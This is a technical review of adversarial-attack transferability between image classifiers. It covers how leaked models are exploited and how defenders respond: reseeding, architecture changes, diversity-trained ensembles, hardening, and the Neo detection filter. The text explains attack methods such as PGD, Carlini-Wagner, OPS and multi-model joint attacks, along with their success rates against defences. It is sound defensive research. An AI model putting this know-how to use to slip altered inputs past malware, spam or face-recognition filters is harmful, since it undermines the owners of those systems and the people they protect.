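More input features give the owner more ways to make versions differ. On a plane the boundary can tilt only up or down, but with *d* features it can tilt in *d* − 1 perpendicular directions. An attack that exploits one tilt has no effect on a version tilted in a perpendicular direction. Ding and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to extend their proofs to higher dimensions.

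But an attacker can ignore the tilts and use what all the versions have in common. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that pushing an input against the ordinary SVM's weights, w\*, eventually fools every linear classifier that gets the training set right. The proof relies on the fact that w\* is a weighted sum of training examples, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other classifier with weights w and constant b,

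w · w\* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) > 0

because each yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive when the classifier is right. The angle between the two sets of weights is therefore less than 90 degrees.

Whatever its hidden point, a hidden-data version meets this condition if it still classifies the original training set correctly. An attacker can compute w\* from the training data or estimate it by averaging leaked versions. In the two-dimensional example, the average of versions 1 and 2 points in exactly the direction of w\*. The theorem does not guarantee that the push is short or that the input keeps its true class, so a large enough tilt could still make the attack impractical.

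Adding a hidden point in a direction that the data never use doesn't stop an attack confined to the directions that the data do use. Such an attack works equally well on every version of the model, as it also does when random starting weights are used to vary the models in least-squares regression. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one added example in an unused direction leaves the best linear model's outputs on ordinary data unchanged, so the owner at least loses no accuracy.

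High dimensions also make direct attacks easier. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, for a fixed attack size and a typical imperfectly aligned model, the probability that an attack preserving the true score exists approaches one as the number of dimensions grows. An owner with a thousand possible tilts may therefore have a thousand different versions, each easy to fool once it leaks.

With more than two classes, Ding and colleagues can treat one pair of classes at a time. Protecting a class against all the others requires combining the attackable regions for every pair, and they have no formula for the best hidden point in that case. Charles and colleagues' result extends more easily to multiple classes. For each class, a single direction eventually fools every linear multi-class classifier that is right on the training data.

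### Deep networks

A deep network turns its input into a list of learned features and then applies a linear classifier to them. Ding and colleagues extend their analysis from the plane to this feature space. To do this, they need a way to create real inputs with the chosen features. They also need the features to be laid out like the two discs, but accept that this may not hold exactly.

Another difficulty is that the owner trains each version from scratch, so each learns its own features. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows that two networks can compute the same function even though one's features are a rotated copy of the other's. An attack on the input then transfers perfectly, while an attack computed on the features mostly fails. So even if the hidden points are far apart in feature space, the same inputs may still fool the resulting networks.

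Tramèr and colleagues built an attack without using any model. They took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average handwritten 7 and shifted each digit along it towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, the kind designed for images. An attacker who has some of the training set could still find this direction if the hidden data changed.

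They also built a case in which attacks did not transfer. They altered two central pixels to have the same sign in every image of a 7 and opposite signs in every image of a 3. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, relied on it. Small changes fooled each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other, and an attack had to combine both kinds of change to fool both models. Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks had transferred. Hidden data could protect a deep network in the same way if it made each version rely on different features of real inputs. The SVM analysis cannot show whether it does, and Ding and colleagues' method for deep networks chooses hidden data by testing attacks on trained candidates.

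## Experiments: new seeds, other architectures and models trained to differ

Retraining a deep network from a new seed stops some attacks built on the old one. How many it stops depends mostly on how much the attacker changes the picture. Changes that only just fool the leaked model rarely fool a model trained from another seed, but somewhat larger changes usually fool both. Switching to another architecture can stop more attacks, as can training methods designed to make models differ. Some ways of hardening models instead give them more weaknesses in common.

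### What a new seed changes

In *TREND* (2020), Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues trained ten copies of each of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Only the seed differed between copies. They tested attacks computed on each copy against the other nine, counting only photographs that both copies classified correctly. One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step many times while keeping each colour value within a fixed distance of the original. With a limit of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (written 8/255), between 49% and 98% of the PGD attacks transferred, depending on the architecture, the data and the optimiser.

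Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialisation has no significant effect, because the number of attacks that transferred hardly varied from one pair of seeds to the next. For ResNet18, a common convolutional network, an average of 8,166 out of 9,085 attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred, with a standard deviation of only 104. This small spread shows that it matters little which new seed is chosen, but changing the seed still has an effect. All of these attacks worked on the model they were made for, and a new seed stopped an average of 10% of them. For VGG11, an older design, a new seed stopped 41% of attacks.

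In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) found much lower rates. They trained one network on MNIST digits and 100 more that differed from it only in their initial weights, then used the first network to make 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 digits. On average, an altered digit fooled 8% of the other networks. When they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a deeper network, the average was 36%.

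Individual pictures varied widely around these averages. On MNIST, the rate had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all altered digits but only 0.02 among altered versions of the same digit, so an attacker's chances depended mostly on the starting picture. Katzir and Elovici also checked whether an attacker could tell in advance which attacks would work. They trained two substitutes that differed only in their initial weights, computed matching attacks on both and tried them on the same 100 targets. The two attacks had the same outcome 80% of the time, but mostly because both failed. Among attacks that fooled at least one target, the outcomes matched only 27% of the time.

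Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer attacks are of little use to anyone who must not fail, such as a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system. That seems right for a single attempt with one substitute model. Their conclusion is less reassuring for the owner of a spam or malware filter, whose attackers can fail many times with few consequences. An attacker can also improve the odds by computing one input that fools several substitutes, which they did not try.

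Two earlier studies had proposed new starting points as a defence. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, trained pools of networks from different starting points. The attacker studied one network and altered pictures to fool it, and a random member of the pool then classified those pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the studied network's accuracy to 0%, but a random member of a pool of ten classified 82% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 85% of unaltered ones.

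Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, concluded that each initialisation has "its own vulnerable spots". They based this on plots of where one attack ended up on networks with different initial weights. The points are widely scattered, but each plot covers only two randomly chosen input values, and none shows whether an input that fools one network also fools the others.

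Their defence gives a better indication of how much the networks share. They built a network with two switching blocks, each holding 30 versions of the same layers trained from different initial weights, and picked one version per block at random for each input, giving 900 possible combinations. Targeted PGD attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, still succeeded 51% of the time on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and full knowledge of every combination. The same attack always succeeded against other randomised defences that reduced accuracy by about as much. New initial weights therefore stopped about half of the attacks in this test.

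### How far the attack goes

Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the change to the picture. Ravikumar and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model prefer a wrong class by a chosen margin, called the confidence. At confidence 0, the attack stops just across the boundary between the two classes. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the same ten copies in every row.

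| Attack | Average length of the change | Share that transfers to another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | 0.18 | 4% |
| DeepFool, which heads for the nearest boundary | 0.41 | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 30 | 0.99 | 83% |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 1.41 | 90% |

A researcher could therefore conclude from the same networks that a new seed stops nearly every attack or almost none. The results that favoured new seeds mostly came from short attacks. Katzir and Elovici used a method that moves along the first network's boundary and leaves the altered picture very close to it. Zhou and colleagues measured the 82% accuracy at confidence 0. At confidence 20, which made the changes about 3.5 times as long, accuracy fell to 59%.

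Zhou and colleagues also tested a replacement that takes less compute to make, a copy of the attacked network with a little random noise added to its weights. It classified 70% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at confidence 0, but only 9% at confidence 5 and 0.2% at confidence 10. The noise moves the decision boundary enough to defeat an attack that has barely crossed it, but the copy keeps the original's weakness. The pool of separately trained networks classified 73% correctly at confidence 10.

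Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, the average transfer rate fell from 8% to 2% on MNIST and from 36% to 23% on CIFAR-10 when the second model had to make the same mistake as the first. The switching defence was also tested only against targeted attacks, which makes it look stronger than it would against an attacker who accepts any error. For a malware filter with only two classes, the two goals are the same, because the only possible error on a malicious file is the one the attacker wants.

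An attacker with several models can do better than one with a single leaked copy. Zhou and colleagues computed attacks jointly on ten networks from a pool of 100, then had another ten random networks from the same pool vote on the altered pictures. The new group resisted attacks at confidence 0 but was clearly weaker from confidence 10 up. Fooling ten networks at once also required much larger changes to the pictures than fooling one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, reports that attacks using several source models work consistently well on convolutional networks and less predictably on transformers, a newer architecture. Attacks using several variants of a single network tend to do worse, largely because the variants are too similar.

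An attack's success also depends on how the attacker combines the models. The usual method averages their gradients, but the model with the largest gradient can dominate the average, so the attack fools that model and misses the others. Ravikumar and colleagues instead averaged the signs of the models' gradients at each pixel, so that every model counted equally. This raised the success rate of joint attacks by a factor of up to 1.56 without extra computation. Tests of new seeds that use only one source model or simple averaging therefore understate what an attacker as well equipped as the one in the Gmail study can do.

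### Gradient alignment

The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained on the same data have partly aligned gradients, meaning that similar changes to a picture raise the loss of both. Demontis and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* It extends the rule for linear classifiers to curved models by replacing the weights with gradients. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the leaked model's loss and the replacement's loss for the same picture, and θ the angle between them. If the attacker makes a small change of length *e* along g₁, the replacement's loss rises by approximately

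*e* ‖g₂‖ cos θ

The length of g₂ measures how sensitive the replacement is to small changes in general, and cos θ measures how much of that sensitivity the attacker can exploit through the leaked model. To estimate how closely two models align, researchers compute both models' gradients for each picture in a set, scale each gradient to length 1, multiply the two number by number and add up the products. The sum is the cosine for that picture, and they average the cosines over the set.

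The formula also helps to explain why longer attacks transfer so much better. In the table above, the PGD attack is about eight times as long as the shortest attack that crosses the boundary. If the replacement's boundary is equally far away and the linear formula holds, the longer attack crosses it whenever cos θ is above ⅛, or θ is below about 83 degrees. The same attack can therefore fool both models even when their gradients are almost at right angles. This is only a rough guide for a deep network, because its gradient changes direction along the path of the attack.

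Hsu and colleagues searched a set of near-best models for the one that best withstood attacks on the original. The stronger the attack, the less that model resembled the original. A replacement that stops a weak attack may therefore be too similar to the original to stop a stronger one.

Two networks' attack directions can begin to align at the start of training. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks from different random weights and measured the angle between their attack directions after each step. Before training, the angle was close to 90 degrees, as expected for two random directions among 3,072 colour values. In 100,000 random pairs of directions, the smallest angle was 85 degrees. In one experiment, two networks learning to tell cats from dogs each took a single step on a different batch of 128 pictures,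 and the angle fell below 40 degrees even though both networks were still no better than chance at the task.

BenShmuel traced this to the first layer. The first training step changed the weights of different neurons in similar directions, even across two networks trained on different pictures. This may be because each change is a weighted sum of the pictures in the batch, and photographs have much in common. The effect was stronger with the Adam optimiser than with ordinary gradient descent. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the same amount however small its gradient is, so the shared direction quickly outweighs the random starting weights.

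The size of the training steps may matter for an owner who wants a different model. BenShmuel trained pairs of networks to tell aeroplanes from cars with two learning rates (step sizes), 0.01 and 0.0001. Accuracy was about the same at both rates, but the angles between the networks' attack directions still differed greatly between the rates after training had settled. BenShmuel suspects that strong early alignment persists, so a lower rate might produce more distinct models without reducing accuracy. But the experiments measured angles, not successful attacks, and used only two classes at a time. BenShmuel also treated an angle of 140 degrees as 40, although at 140 degrees an attack on one model would lower the other's loss instead of raising it.

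### Other optimisers and architectures

Ravikumar and colleagues found that the optimiser affected transfer more than the seed did. Carlini–Wagner attacks built on networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) transferred well to networks trained with Adam, but seldom the other way. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at confidence 30, the transfer rate was 88% from SGD to Adam and 15% from Adam to SGD. This suggests that an owner whose leaked model was trained with Adam should train the replacement with SGD.

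However, the asymmetry may come mostly from the attack method. Reaching confidence 30 with Carlini–Wagner required an average change of 0.99 on the SGD networks but 0.27 on the Adam networks, so the attacks that failed to transfer, those built on the Adam networks, made much smaller changes. With PGD, which gave both kinds of network the same limit, the transfer rates in the two directions were 92% and 95% for ResNet18. On the other two architectures, PGD attacks still transferred better from SGD to Adam than from Adam to SGD, but the gap was much smaller than with Carlini–Wagner.

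Switching optimisers also did not reliably lower transfer. When an SGD model leaked, replacing it with an Adam-trained model rather than another SGD model cut the transfer rate of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 62% for one version of VGG11. The rate stayed at about 90% for ResNet18 and rose from 59% to 78% for the plain VGG11. An owner would have to test their particular pair of models, and an attacker can try the other optimiser too, as with linear models.

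Changing the architecture has a larger effect on average, but the effect again depends on the direction of transfer. Ravikumar and colleagues found that attacks built on VGG networks transferred to ResNets more readily than attacks built on ResNets transferred to VGGs. They advise defenders to avoid ResNets because attacks from many sources fooled these networks. They also found less transfer on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, than on the two smaller datasets.

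*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives more recent ImageNet figures for untargeted attacks computed on a ResNet-50 and tried on three classifiers with other architectures. The test used 500 photographs that all the models had classified correctly. The comparison included PGD and OPS. OPS is designed to transfer, and it alters the picture in various ways while computing the attack.

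| Limit on the change | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |

Switching to another architecture seems to stop PGD attacks, but it protects well against OPS only if the attacker has to keep the changes small. The risk also depends on which model the attack was built on. With the larger limit on changes, OPS attacks built on a ConvNeXt-B, a more modern network, fooled the other architectures 95.5% of the time. An owner therefore can't infer the risk from the replacement's design alone.

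*Shared Vulnerabilities* questions results at 16/255 because a change that large may simply damage the picture instead of exploiting a weakness that the models share. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class at the same limit, OPS succeeded only 11.7% of the time. The objection matters for explaining transfer, but for an owner whose filter lets a prohibited picture through, it matters only if the damage also makes the picture useless to the attacker.

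Switching to a radically different kind of model can even make attacks more successful. Katzir and Elovici tried their attacks on 100 random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The altered digits fooled the forests 74% of the time on average, compared with 8% for networks that shared the source's architecture. The correlation between the two rates was only 0.24, so attacks that worked on networks often didn't work on forests, and vice versa. The forests' rate may be higher because small changes fool them more easily in general, which would outweigh any benefit from the different design.

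Ravikumar and colleagues got better results by reducing the detail in the input. They trained networks on images with only one or two bits (two or four levels) per colour value. Attacks on ordinary networks seldom transferred to these models, although attacks on the two-bit networks transferred to others more easily. But as with other changes to input processing, an attacker can train substitutes the same way.

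### Training models to differ

Changing the seed or architecture leaves it to chance whether two models have different weaknesses. From 2019, researchers added terms to the training loss that penalise shared weaknesses. They mostly wanted to build ensembles, groups of models that classify an input together. An owner could instead use such models one at a time and keep the others in reserve. Shan and colleagues later tested ensembles as a way to recover from leaks.

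The first methods for training models to differ worked through the models' outputs or gradients. According to *Learning from Peers* (2025), Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) encourages models to give different scores to classes other than the top one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes another method, GAL, as reducing the number of dimensions in which adversarial examples can lie.

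*DVERGE* (2020) proposes a more direct approach, in which each model learns to withstand changes that confuse the others. Suppose the group contains models *i* and *j*. Training takes a photograph xₛ, perhaps of a cat, and another photograph x, perhaps of a truck. It alters the cat slightly until an internal layer of model *j*, written hⱼ, responds almost as it does to the truck:

zⱼ = the z that minimises ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)‖², with no colour value more than ε from xₛ

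The result still looks like a cat to a person. Training then adjusts model *i* so that it classifies the altered picture as a cat, by reducing the sum

Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(fᵢ(zⱼ), yₛ)

where fᵢ is model *i*'s output, yₛ is the correct label and L is the loss. Model *i* learns not to rely on the faint patterns that mislead model *j*, and the other models learn the same about model *i*.

In groups of three models, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one DVERGE model also fooled another. The figure was 60–70% for ADP and more than 80% between two of the three GAL models. ADP can therefore make models score the wrong classes differently without giving them different weaknesses.

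*TRS* (2021) applies the idea of gradient alignment directly. For each pair of models it adds a penalty with two parts:

λₐ |cos θ| + λ_b max(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖)

The first part pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. The second keeps both gradients small everywhere within a set distance of the picture, because if they turn sharply nearby, their angle at the original picture is a poor guide to a long attack. A smooth model also has smaller gradients, so the same change raises its loss less. The factors λₐ and λ_b weight the two parts.

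The computation required grows quickly with the number of models. TRS applies its penalty to every pair, so three models need three terms and ten need 45. Each term also requires differentiating the gradients themselves, which takes more computation than ordinary training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) concludes that most methods of this kind either require a lot of computation or reduce accuracy considerably, and presents a newer method, LOTOS, that lowers transfer between models.

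An owner who trains replacements one at a time could keep the leaked models fixed and compare only the new model with them. That would need one term for each leaked model, so nine after the ninth leak. But because the leaked models would stay fixed, only the new model could be trained to differ.

An attacker can fool several models at once even when attacks transfer poorly between any two of them. If the boundaries of *N* linear models all lie at distance *d* from an input and their weights are at right angles to one another, one change of length *d*√*N* can cross all *N* boundaries. Fooling ten models therefore takes a change only about 3.2 times as long as fooling one. In this ideal case, the joint attack would have no effect on an eleventh model at right angles to the other ten, so deploying one new model would be a better defence than letting the ten vote. But if all eleven fit the same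 training data, the common direction that Charles and colleagues found would eventually fool all of them.

Attacks designed for particular ensembles exposed other problems. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated ADP and twelve other published defences, all of which had already undergone tests meant to be adaptive. Ravikumar and colleagues used their own joint attack to test an ensemble of three networks: an ordinary one, one trained on one-bit colour and one trained on two-bit colour. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 0.01, the ensemble was 8.4 times as robust as the ordinary network alone, but only 1.3 times as robust as the one-bit network. Most of the gain therefore came from the coarser input, not from combining different models.

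The low rates for DVERGE are for attacks computed on one model and tried on another from the same group, which corresponds to an attacker who reuses a leaked copy. An attacker who knows the method could instead train a new model to differ from the leaked one in the same way. If models trained this way tend to resemble each other, attacks computed on the attacker's model would also work on the owner's replacement.

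### Hardening the replacement

After a leak, the owner still has the old model and can use it to make adversarial examples for training the replacement. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested a general form of this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by training ImageNet classifiers partly on attacks computed on other, fixed models. One of these classifiers won the first round of a 2017 competition in which other entrants attacked it without access to its parameters. They also proved an upper bound on the error under future attacks that are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training.

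They also found that some hardened models can look safer than they are. A network trained on its own single-step attacks had an error rate of 26.6% against a new single-step attack computed on that network, but 36.3% against attacks computed on an ordinary network with a different design. Training had made the network's gradients misleading without removing the weakness. Owners who test a replacement only with attacks computed on the replacement could miss this.

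This kind of hardening does not protect the replacement once it leaks too. When Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker a network hardened with other models' attacks, the network's accuracy fell to about 0%, the same as an ordinary network's. A network picked at random from a pool of ten hardened ones classified 64% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at confidence 20, slightly more than the 59% for a pool of ordinary networks.

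The standard form of adversarial training, which can make models more alike, computes new attacks on the model throughout training. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained hardened versions of 36 architectures. It then computed attacks on ordinary and hardened versions of small models of four designs, and tried these attacks on larger models of eight designs. With a limit of 16/255, the larger models correctly classified the following shares of 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs.

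| Source of the attack | Hardened target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened model | 13% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | 48% | 33% |

A hardened replacement was a better choice than an ordinary one if the leaked model was ordinary, but a worse choice if the leaked model was also hardened. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the image features the models respond to. In an ostrich photograph, the bird's head, body and legs most influenced a hardened network's output, while an ordinary network responded more to feather texture and patches of background. Many different models can use an ostrich's shape to identify it, so an attack that disrupts the shape tends to affect them all.

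The limit of 16/255 is eight times the limit used during hardening. Even at 5/255, PGD attacks computed directly on the hardened models reduced the accuracy of every one to 13% or less. The 13% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how accurate they would be under smaller changes, but the large gap between 13% and 48% on the same targets shows that the source matters.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* tested the smaller limit of 4/255 on other ImageNet models. PGD attacks computed on one hardened classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. Attacks computed directly on the same classifiers succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time, so transferred attacks worked about 10–32% as often as direct ones, depending on the pair. Among ordinary classifiers, PGD attacks computed on a ResNet-50 always fooled that model but fooled the others at most 3.6% of the time. Hardened models therefore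 shared a larger proportion of their weaknesses, though they had fewer overall. OPS, the stronger transfer attack, succeeded on average 5.9% of the time against hardened classifiers and 14.3% against ordinary ones.

Replacing an ordinary model with a hardened one worked best. None of seven attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a hardened model with the same architecture more than 2.2% of the time at 4/255. But an attacker who expects this change can download or train a hardened substitute, which raises the rate to about 5.8%, the figure found between hardened models. Hardening also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of about seven percentage points on CIFAR-10 for a version that stopped 57% of direct attacks.

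The overlap can be almost complete when two models harden the same component. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also tested systems that answer questions about images, each combining the same language model with a different image-reading network. Attacks computed through one hardened network, FARE, succeeded 11.6% of the time on a system using another, SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for attacks computed directly on the SimCLIP system. Switching from FARE to SimCLIP would therefore have offered almost no protection.

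A defender can avoid training a new classifier by keeping the leaked one and changing the filter that cleans pictures before they reach it. The same research tested eight filters with one fixed classifier. Some blurred or compressed the picture, while others used image-generating models to remove suspicious detail. An attack that ignored the filters succeeded between 5% and 33% of the time at 4/255. An attacker without access to any of the eight raised that to between 58% and 96% by computing the attack through a ninth filter. Switching among filters like these, even at random, would therefore do little to protect a classifier whose parameters have leaked.

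## Random hidden data with an input filter: the Neo system

Most attacks computed on a leaked image classifier also fool a replacement trained with random hidden data. Shan and colleagues therefore designed Neo, a system with a filter meant to recognise these attacks as they arrive. The filter compares the replacement's response to each input with the leaked model's response. In tests, it caught nearly every attack after one leak and about four in five after seven. But the attacker in these tests had only a tenth of the training data, and one with all of it could probably get past the filter after far fewer leaks.

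### Training a new version

Neo adds unrelated pictures to each class's training examples. For example, the owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier could add photographs of stop signs to the examples for "frog". The model then learns to classify stop signs as frogs, without gaining a new class. Each class gets a different kind of picture, because training could become unstable if the same kind appeared under several labels. The next version of the model uses other pictures, or assigns the same pictures to other classes.

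Shan and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a program that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image, to produce enough kinds of picture. Their GAN made faces from lists of 512 numbers. Similar lists give similar faces, so Neo picks a random central list for each class and samples many others close to it. Shan and colleagues estimate that the GAN could produce at least 2⁵¹² different sets of faces, far too many for an attacker to try one by one.

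Neo trains each version from scratch, with the same architecture and settings, to minimise

Σ ℓ(y, F(x)) over real examples + λ Σ ℓ(*l*, F(x)) over hidden examples

Here F is the model, ℓ is the loss, y is a real example's correct label, and *l* is the label that Neo assigned to a hidden example. The factor λ sets how much the hidden examples count.

A model trained this way might process the faces separately from the real examples. An attacker could then imitate the internal features of real examples, which would probably be similar in every version. To prevent this, Neo adds another penalty to the loss, which mixes the two kinds of example together:

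−(1/N) Σᵢ log (Sᵢ / Aᵢ)

N is the number of examples, and xᵢ is the features of example *i*. Sᵢ is the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²) over all other examples *j* with the same label as example *i*, and Aᵢ is the same sum over all other examples, whatever their label. The penalty is small when each example is close to others with its own label and far from those with other labels. Since real frogs and the faces labelled "frog" share a label, training pushes the network to give them similar features.

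### How the filter recognises an attack

An attacker with the leaked model usually alters an input until that model gives the wrong label a probability close to 100%. In Shan and colleagues' tests, more than 97% of PGD attacks reached 100% on the leaked versions. The replacement may give the input the same wrong label, but the probability tends to be lower because the attacker could not adjust the input using the replacement. Genuine inputs seldom show this gap, since both models learned from the same real examples.

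For each input x, Neo takes the label y that the replacement has chosen and computes

Δ(x) = the largest value, over all leaked versions *j*, of ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(F_j(x), y)

The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to y. Neo flags the input as an attack if Δ is at or above a threshold T. The owner sets T by running genuine inputs through the system and choosing the value of Δ that only a small share of them, such as 5%, reach. That share is the false-positive rate.

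Suppose T is 0.5 and an attacker alters a picture of a malignant skin lesion to get it classified as harmless. The leaked model gives "harmless" a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01, and the replacement gives it 40%, for a loss of 0.92. The difference of 0.91 exceeds T, so Neo flags the picture. For a genuine picture of a harmless lesion, the two models might give probabilities of 95% and 93%. The losses then differ by 0.02, and the picture passes.

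When the leaked model's confidence is close to 100%, a threshold of 0.5 flags any input that the replacement classifies with less than 61% confidence. An owner could apply this 61% cutoff without the leaked model, but it would also reject every genuine picture that is hard to classify. If the leaked model's confidence in a picture is just as low, the picture is probably difficult rather than altered. Neo's false alarms are therefore genuine inputs that the replacement classifies with less confidence than one of the leaked versions does.

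Neo does not flag attacks that fail to fool the replacement, because the replacement gives the wrong label a low probability and outputs a different one. These inputs do no harm, and an owner who wants to detect them can look for inputs that the versions classify differently.

### Theorem 6.1

Shan and colleagues support the filter with a theorem about a much simpler case. They treat the leaked model F and the replacement G as linear near the altered input, with the same slope *a*:

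F(x) = *a*x + b_F and G(x) = *a*x + b_G

D is the distance between the two constants, b_F and b_G. The loss is the squared distance between a model's output and the attacker's target label, not the logarithmic loss in the actual filter. The attacker reduces F's loss to at most γ, and the attack transfers if G's loss is at most some larger value γ′. Theorem 6.1 states that

- if D > √γ′ − √γ, the attack does not transfer;
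- if the attack does transfer, then with probability *p* its loss on G exceeds its loss on F by more than T = D(D + 2√γ − 4√γ*p*).

To see where T comes from, let *r* be F's error on the altered input, which lies between −√γ and √γ, and suppose b_G is the larger constant. G's error is *r* + D, so the losses differ by

(*r* + D)² − *r*² = D² + 2D*r*

The difference is smallest when *r* is −√γ, where it equals D(D − 2√γ). This is the theorem's value of T for *p* = 1. For lower values of *p*, the proof assumes that *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

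If γ is 1, γ′ is 25, D is 4 and *p* is 0.95, the guaranteed difference is 8.8. An owner whose models differ by less than this on genuine inputs can tell them apart from attack inputs. But if D and *p* are both 1, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. For a guarantee when *p* is 1, the versions have to differ by more than 2√γ, where √γ is the largest error the attack leaves on the leaked model.

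The claim that attacks do not transfer when D > √γ′ − √γ is too strong. With the same γ and γ′, the attack always transfers when D is 4 or less and never when D is above 6. In between, it transfers for some values of *r*, although the theorem rules out transfer whenever D is above 4. This error does not affect the formula for T.

The assumption of equal slopes is a bigger limitation, because the shift can then only be up or down. An attacker who stops where *r* = −D/2 gets the same loss from both models, so the filter has nothing to detect. The attacker has to guess the direction of the shift, but would be right half the time. Shan and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a lucky guess is very unlikely with a deep network because hidden data shift it in one of a huge number of directions, but the theorem does not cover that case.

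### How well the filter worked

Shan and colleagues tested Neo on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, skin-cancer images in seven classes, and faces of 1,283 people. For each task they trained 100 versions of the model, then picked some at random as the leaked models and another as the replacement. They ran targeted attacks using PGD, Carlini–Wagner and EAD, a variant of Carlini–Wagner that measures the size of a change differently. Hidden data had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 92.1% to 91.4%.

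Most of the protection came from the filter. Without it, 86.6% of attacks succeeded against the next version. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on every task after one leak, and with a rate of 1%, it caught at least 98.9%.

The filter became less effective as more versions leaked, because a compound attack is less closely fitted to any single version. For PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, Δ fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven. This means the probability that the leaked model assigned to the wrong label fell from about five times the replacement's to about 1.8 times. After seven leaks, the filter caught 81% of attacks.

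Neo's filter caught stronger attacks more easily. When the attacker could change the picture more, PGD transferred better but also fitted the leaked versions more closely, so Neo withstood more leaks. The filter therefore works best against the longer attacks that a new seed alone hardly stops.

A false-positive rate of 5% is high for a service with many users. Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack. Of a million inputs, the filter would flag about 990 attacks but also about 50,000 genuine inputs, so only about 2% of the flagged inputs would be attacks. If the service rejects everything it flags, losing those genuine inputs hurts users far more than the small loss of accuracy from hidden data. With no false positives, Neo could withstand only about four leaks under PGD attacks, compared with seven at a false-positive rate of 4%.

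One of Shan and colleagues' tests raises doubts about how much the hidden data contribute. They trained pairs of versions on very similar sets of faces to find out how different the sets had to be for the filter to work. The filter caught more than 98% of attacks once the central lists for the two sets differed by a total of 0.4 across all 512 numbers, out of a possible 512. The two sets of faces must have been almost alike, because that is an average difference of less than 0.001 per number, while the lists within each set varied around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.3.

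Small differences in the training data can change the network that training produces, much as a new random seed does. The filter may therefore rely largely on differences that arise whenever an owner retrains a network. Testing the filter on versions that differed only in their seeds would help settle this, but Shan and colleagues did not report such a test. If the filter worked equally well on those versions, owners could use it without hidden data.

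### Number of breaches recoverable

To measure protection over several leaks, Shan and colleagues introduced the "number of breaches recoverable", which is how many leaks an owner can recover from before attacks built on the leaked versions succeed too often against the next version. In their tests, they set the limit at a 20% success rate. The results are averages over repeated runs, so they may not be whole numbers.

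Shan and colleagues chose 20% partly because models often misclassify close to that share of ordinary inputs, citing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as examples. Neo's versions did misclassify about 22% of inputs on ImageNet, but only 9% on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on faces. They also point out that an attacker with a 20% success rate needs five attempts on average. At a security checkpoint that uses face recognition, one success in five attempts would be a serious failure.

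Shan and colleagues compared Neo with other ways of making models differ, deploying one model at a time and replacing it after each leak. One was TRS, which penalises models for having aligned gradients. Another, by Abdelnabi and Fritz, trains each model to withstand attacks computed on the others. The comparison also included a version of this second method in which every model had a different combination of architecture and optimiser.

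The last alternative was a trapdoor defence. The owner deliberately trains a weakness into the model, and attacks computed on that model tend to exploit it. These attacks carry a pattern that a detector can recognise. Each new version gets a different trapdoor, and the owner keeps checking for the patterns linked to the old ones.

| Method | Breaches recoverable, across all tasks and attacks |
|---|---|
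| Neo, with 5% false positives | 7.1–10.9 |
| TRS | 0.1–0.9 |
| Abdelnabi and Fritz | 0.2–1.7 |
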